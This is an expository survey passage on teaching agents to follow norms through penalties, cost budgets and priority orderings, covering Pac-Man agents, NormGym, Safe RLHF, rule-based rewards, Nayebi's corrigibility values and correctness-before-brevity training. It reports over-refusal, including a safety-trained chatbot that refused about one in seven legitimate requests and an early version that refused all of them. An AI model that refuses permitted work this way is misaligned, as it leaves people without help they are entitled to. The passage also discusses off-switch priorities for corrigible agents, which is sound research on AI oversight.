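Neufeld and colleagues also trained DQN agents on pictures of the game. They converted each picture to greyscale, shrank it to a third of its height and width, and combined two consecutive frames so that the network could detect movement. The Vegan agents averaged only 0.0009 violations per game. The Vegetarian agents averaged 0.10 forbidden ghosts eaten per game, because frightened ghosts turn pale and their colours are hard to distinguish. The Hungry agents missed the deadline in 14% of games on average, though the best missed it in only 7%.

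Training failed for the norm sets that combined Hungry with other norms. In HungryVegan, the Vegan penalty follows as soon as Pac-Man eats a ghost, so the network soon connects the two. The Hungry penalty arrives only when the score reaches 100, at least a dozen moves into the game. Pac-Man incurs it by not going for a power pellet and a ghost earlier, but the last move before the penalty is eating an ordinary food pellet, which is usually a good move. To discover the earlier mistake, the agent has to pass the penalty back through its value estimates for all the moves in between, while the Vegan penalty keeps discouraging it from eating the ghost that would have prevented the Hungry penalty.

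The other agents' inputs included the current score, which probably made the deadline easier to anticipate. Neufeld and colleagues suggest giving small intermediate rewards for progress towards a duty, but existing techniques for this would need considerable adaptation to work with norms. Applying the penalty earlier, as Massiani and colleagues recommend, might also help.

The game supplied the correct labels to the automata, and the network received the automata's states directly, so even these agents did not have to recognise violations in the pictures. A robot with only a camera would also have to handle errors in a learned detector.

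### Comparison with planning methods

Two other methods had already produced results for Vegan and Vegetarian in this setting. *Policy fixes*, which Adam and Eiter introduced in 2025, look for the smallest change to an agent's decisions that would make it comply. A planner written in answer set programming finds the change. OFTEN-DeepRL, which Lopez-Miguel and colleagues published the same year, builds such corrections into a deep learning agent. Neufeld and colleagues compared their agents with the results that Lopez-Miguel and colleagues had reported:

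| Method | Vegan: violations | Vegan: score | Vegetarian: violations | Vegetarian: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN with penalties | 0.009 | 869 | 0.053 | 1,214 |
| PPO with penalties | 0.005 | 839 | 0.024 | 963 |
| OFTEN-DeepRL | 0.06 | 825 | 0.03 | 1,139 |
| Policy fixes | 0.19 | 793 | 0.05 | 900 |

For Vegan, the penalty methods did better than OFTEN-DeepRL on both score and norm violations. For Vegetarian, neither penalty method clearly beat it. DQN scored more but broke the norm more often, and PPO did the reverse.

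The comparison also leaves out large differences in the resources each method needs. The penalty agents practised on more games, not counting the search for their weights. The planning methods need less practice, but each training step takes longer because the planner has to run. They also need someone to write an abstract model of the game, and they cover only duties to maintain a condition, so they can't express the Hungry deadline. A designer who has a good model and simple norms might still prefer them, especially if practice is expensive or dangerous.

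### Unfamiliar norms in a simulated community

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests penalties in simulated places, such as a café or a clothing shop, where a new agent has to run an errand. The other agents follow a hidden and deliberately arbitrary norm, for example about which door to use or how to queue. Any agent that breaks the norm gets a red X for one step, and the new agent also loses some reward when it does so. In every test episode, the shortest route to the goal breaks the norm.

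Li and colleagues trained a separate DQN for each of 50 norms, for a million steps each. Without a penalty for violations, the agents completed at least 98% of their tasks. With it, they completed at most 16%, and they finished the task without a violation in at most 13% of episodes. Longer training might help, since the Vegan agents in Pac-Man had 2.5 times as much practice with a single simple norm, but success in Pac-Man doesn't guarantee success elsewhere.

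Li and colleagues also gave the task to seven large language models. The models observed the community for 200 steps, wrote down the norm they inferred and then acted on it, without any training on the penalty. The best model completed the task without a violation in 55.3% of episodes. The models sometimes changed their behaviour after being sanctioned, but they learned little from watching others be sanctioned.

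A language model can therefore use a violation signal without retraining. How strongly it weighs a norm against its task still depends on its earlier training, where developers face the same choice between penalties, priorities and budgets.

### A budget for harmful answers

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the chatbot then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. A single preference has to cover both helpfulness and safety, which can conflict. For example, a detailed answer to someone asking how to become a serial killer may be helpful but is not safe.

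In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) separated helpfulness from harmlessness when training a chatbot. People ranked answers once for each quality and labelled each answer as safe or unsafe. The researchers used the helpfulness rankings to train a reward model. They used the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels to train a cost model, which gives harmful answers a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost. They then trained the chatbot to maximise average reward, using a Lagrange multiplier to keep average cost below a limit.

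Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to be harmless, but this was hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. This is less strict than allowing no violations, because costs can be negative. For example, nine harmless answers with a cost of −1 each would offset one very harmful answer with a cost of 9.

"Safe RLHF: Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" applied constrained learning to Alpaca-7B, a small open language model, in three rounds. On the paper's test questions, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the final model more helpful. These improvements can't be attributed to the constraint on harmfulness alone, because from the second round onwards researchers also attacked the model and added the successful attacks to the training questions.

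Dai and colleagues also compared the adjustable multiplier with seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less put too little emphasis on safety, and weights of 5 or more put too little on helpfulness. Weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced but still did worse than the multiplier on both. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value should give a similar result. The multiplier's advantage may come from adjusting the weight during learning, or the best fixed weight may lie in the untested gap between 2 and 5. The comparison did not include a strict priority ordering.

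Later work has changed how the limit operates. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes one successor that replaces the limit on average cost with a high-confidence guarantee and another that constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method leaves the trained model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates text. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty.

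### Rules that add to the reward

OpenAI developed a version of the weighted sum. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke a safety policy down into simple statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "uses judgmental language". A language model acting as a grader estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each statement is true, and the total reward for an answer is

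$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i.$$

The weights can be negative, as for judgmental language, or positive, as for an apology in a proper refusal. A program fits them to examples in which one answer should rank above another, and aims to make the better answer's total reward at least 1 higher. Suppose the helpfulness model gives 3 to an answer with dangerous instructions and 1 to a polite refusal. The rules must then shift the difference by at least 3 in favour of the refusal. This fitting method resembles the linear program for ranked norms, but it compares only the example answers, not policies. It also needs far less computation, taking a few minutes on a laptop.

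Mu and colleagues compared three large models in a human evaluation:

| Training | Answers free of disallowed content | Legitimate requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The paper combines the two columns into a single score that weighs them equally, on which the rules scored 97.1 and human ratings 91.7. But the ranking depends on how the score is defined. Someone who gave strict priority to avoiding disallowed content would choose the model trained on human ratings, which produced none, even though it refused about one in seven legitimate requests.

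An early version of that model refused every legitimate request in the test and got a perfect safety score, like the car that never leaves the garage. In this case, though, the cause was that the human ratings contained too few examples of bad refusals, so the reward model never learned that refusing a harmless request was wrong.

The grader's quality also mattered. The largest grader judged 93.6% of statements correctly, and the smallest only 43.8%. Models trained with small graders refused too many legitimate requests. Mu and colleagues did not test a budget or a strict priority ordering.

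### Nayebi's five safety values

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes an order of priority for an AI assistant that people can always correct or switch off. Its first value is to wait for human approval. After that come keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing the task. Nayebi calls the combination lexicographic, but the formula is a weighted sum:

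$$U = \alpha_1 U_1 + \alpha_2 U_2 + \alpha_3 U_3 + \alpha_4 U_4 + \alpha_5 U_5, \qquad \alpha_1 > \dots > \alpha_5 > 0.$$

The safety values lie between −1 and 1, and the task value between $-B$ and $B$. With large enough gaps between the weights, the weighted sum imitates a strict priority using finite penalties. If $B = 1$ and an irreversible action receives the full impact penalty of −1, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's conditions. If the impact penalty can be much smaller, $\alpha_4$ has to grow in inverse proportion to the penalty's size, much as in the speeding example.

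For a single decision, Nayebi proves that an agent that maximises this sum exactly will wait for approval, tell the truth and avoid irreversible effects. If the agent's estimates are slightly wrong, the probability of a failure is at most

$$\left(\frac{1}{\Delta_1} + \frac{1}{\Delta_2} + \frac{1}{\Delta_3}\right)(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}} + 4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}}),$$

where the $\Delta$s measure how far the weights exceed the required gaps. The last bracket combines the loss from imperfect planning and the error in the estimated utility. With the weights above, the $\Delta$s are 1, 3 and 1. Errors of 0.01 each then give a bound of about 12%, which is high for an agent that is supposed to be reliably safe. Wider gaps would lower the bound, provided that the errors did not grow along with the weights.

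Nayebi extends the result to many decisions, but under a very restrictive condition. Each $\Delta$ must exceed

$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,(\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \alpha_3 + \alpha_4 + B\alpha_5).$$

By definition, $\Delta_3$ is less than $\alpha_4$. The sum in brackets is more than $4\alpha_4$, because the first three weights are all larger than $\alpha_4$. The condition can therefore hold only if $8\gamma < 1 - \gamma$, so the discount factor must be below 1/9. Increasing the weights doesn't relax this limit, because it also increases the sum. An agent with such a discount factor values a reward two steps away at no more than about 1% of an immediate one. The theorem therefore covers only extremely short-sighted agents, not assistants that plan a long task.

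Nayebi's results are mathematical. Nayebi suggests how to measure each value in a current language model, for example by checking facts to measure truthfulness, but comparing the method with a budget or a true lexicographic rule would need an experiment. Shakerinava and colleagues suggest giving strict priority to keeping an AI system inside a restricted environment, but leave this for future work.

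### Putting correctness before brevity

The most direct tests of priorities in language models use mathematics problems. A correct answer matters more than a short one, but brevity is easier to learn, so a model trained on the sum of a correctness reward and a brevity reward may learn to give short, wrong answers.

Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, trained specialist models for different objectives and used them to teach a single student model with about 30 billion parameters. A program checks each of the student's solutions against the objectives in order of importance, and the specialist for the first failed objective corrects it. For example, a wrong solution goes to a specialist in correct reasoning, and only a solution that passes the higher checks goes to the specialist in brevity. A second step removes any part of a correction that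 would work against a more important specialist, much as Tercan and Prabhu's algorithm adjusts its updates.

On three sets of competition problems, the untrained student answered 71.1% correctly. Training on an equally weighted sum of rewards cut the average length from about 16,300 tokens (words or parts of words) to 6,200, but accuracy fell to 55.9%. With 25 times as much weight on correctness, accuracy was 70.0%. Training by priority raised accuracy to 74.5% and made the solutions somewhat more concise.

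With four specialists and five ranked objectives, the student kept about 90% of the specialists' improvement on the top two objectives. It ended up slightly worse than before training on the next two, which were checking its own work and reasoning efficiently. Jang and colleagues warn that strict routing can leave the lower objectives with too little training, because solutions that fail a higher check never reach the later specialists.

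The comparison was uneven because the student learned from already trained specialists, while the models trained on weighted sums had only the rewards. The margins of error were also wide. In the test with two specialists, the student kept 103% (±15.5 points) of the available gain in accuracy, compared with 73% (±14 points) for the best alternative. Jang and colleagues did not test a budget.

*Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (Yuan, Diao and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison. In one of its setups, a model writes several answers to the same question. Each answer gets an *advantage*, which shows how far its reward is above or below the group's average, and training makes answers with positive advantages more likely. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.5 for correctness and 1 for brevity, the sum is 0.5, so training makes that answer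 more likely. A smaller weight on brevity makes such reversals rarer but can't rule them out.

Their method adds the two advantages when they have the same sign. When they conflict, it shrinks the more important one towards zero without letting it change sign:

$$A = A_1\left[1 - \tanh\!\left(\frac{\alpha\,|A_2|}{|A_1|}\right)\right].$$

(The full version adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero.) With $\alpha = 1$, the wrong answer's combined advantage is about −0.02, so training now discourages that answer very slightly instead of encouraging it.

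With the same data, model and amount of training, the results on six mathematics tests were:

| Training | Correct answers | Answers within the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4% | 56.7% |
| Sum of both advantages | 51.0% | 81.2% |
| Correctness first | 59.9% | 87.6% |

The table shows the version that compares groups of answers. A second version, which evaluates each token separately, improved accuracy even more, from 43.6% to 56.6%.

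The rule is weaker than a strict priority because it guarantees only that answers above average on the main objective rank above those below average. Suppose one answer has a safety advantage of −0.5 and a helpfulness advantage of −1, and another has a safety advantage of −1 and a helpfulness advantage of 2. The first gets a combined advantage of −1.5 and the second about −0.04, so the less safe answer ranks higher.

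Yuan and colleagues also applied the method to two models that process both images and text, ranking safety above helpfulness. One of the methods they compared it with was *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends Dai and colleagues' budget to such models. Yuan and colleagues report that the priority method improved safety and kept helpfulness high in both models. This comes closest to a direct comparison of a priority and a budget in language models. But a budget doesn't reward a model for becoming safer than the limit requires, so a safer result from the priority method was to be expected.
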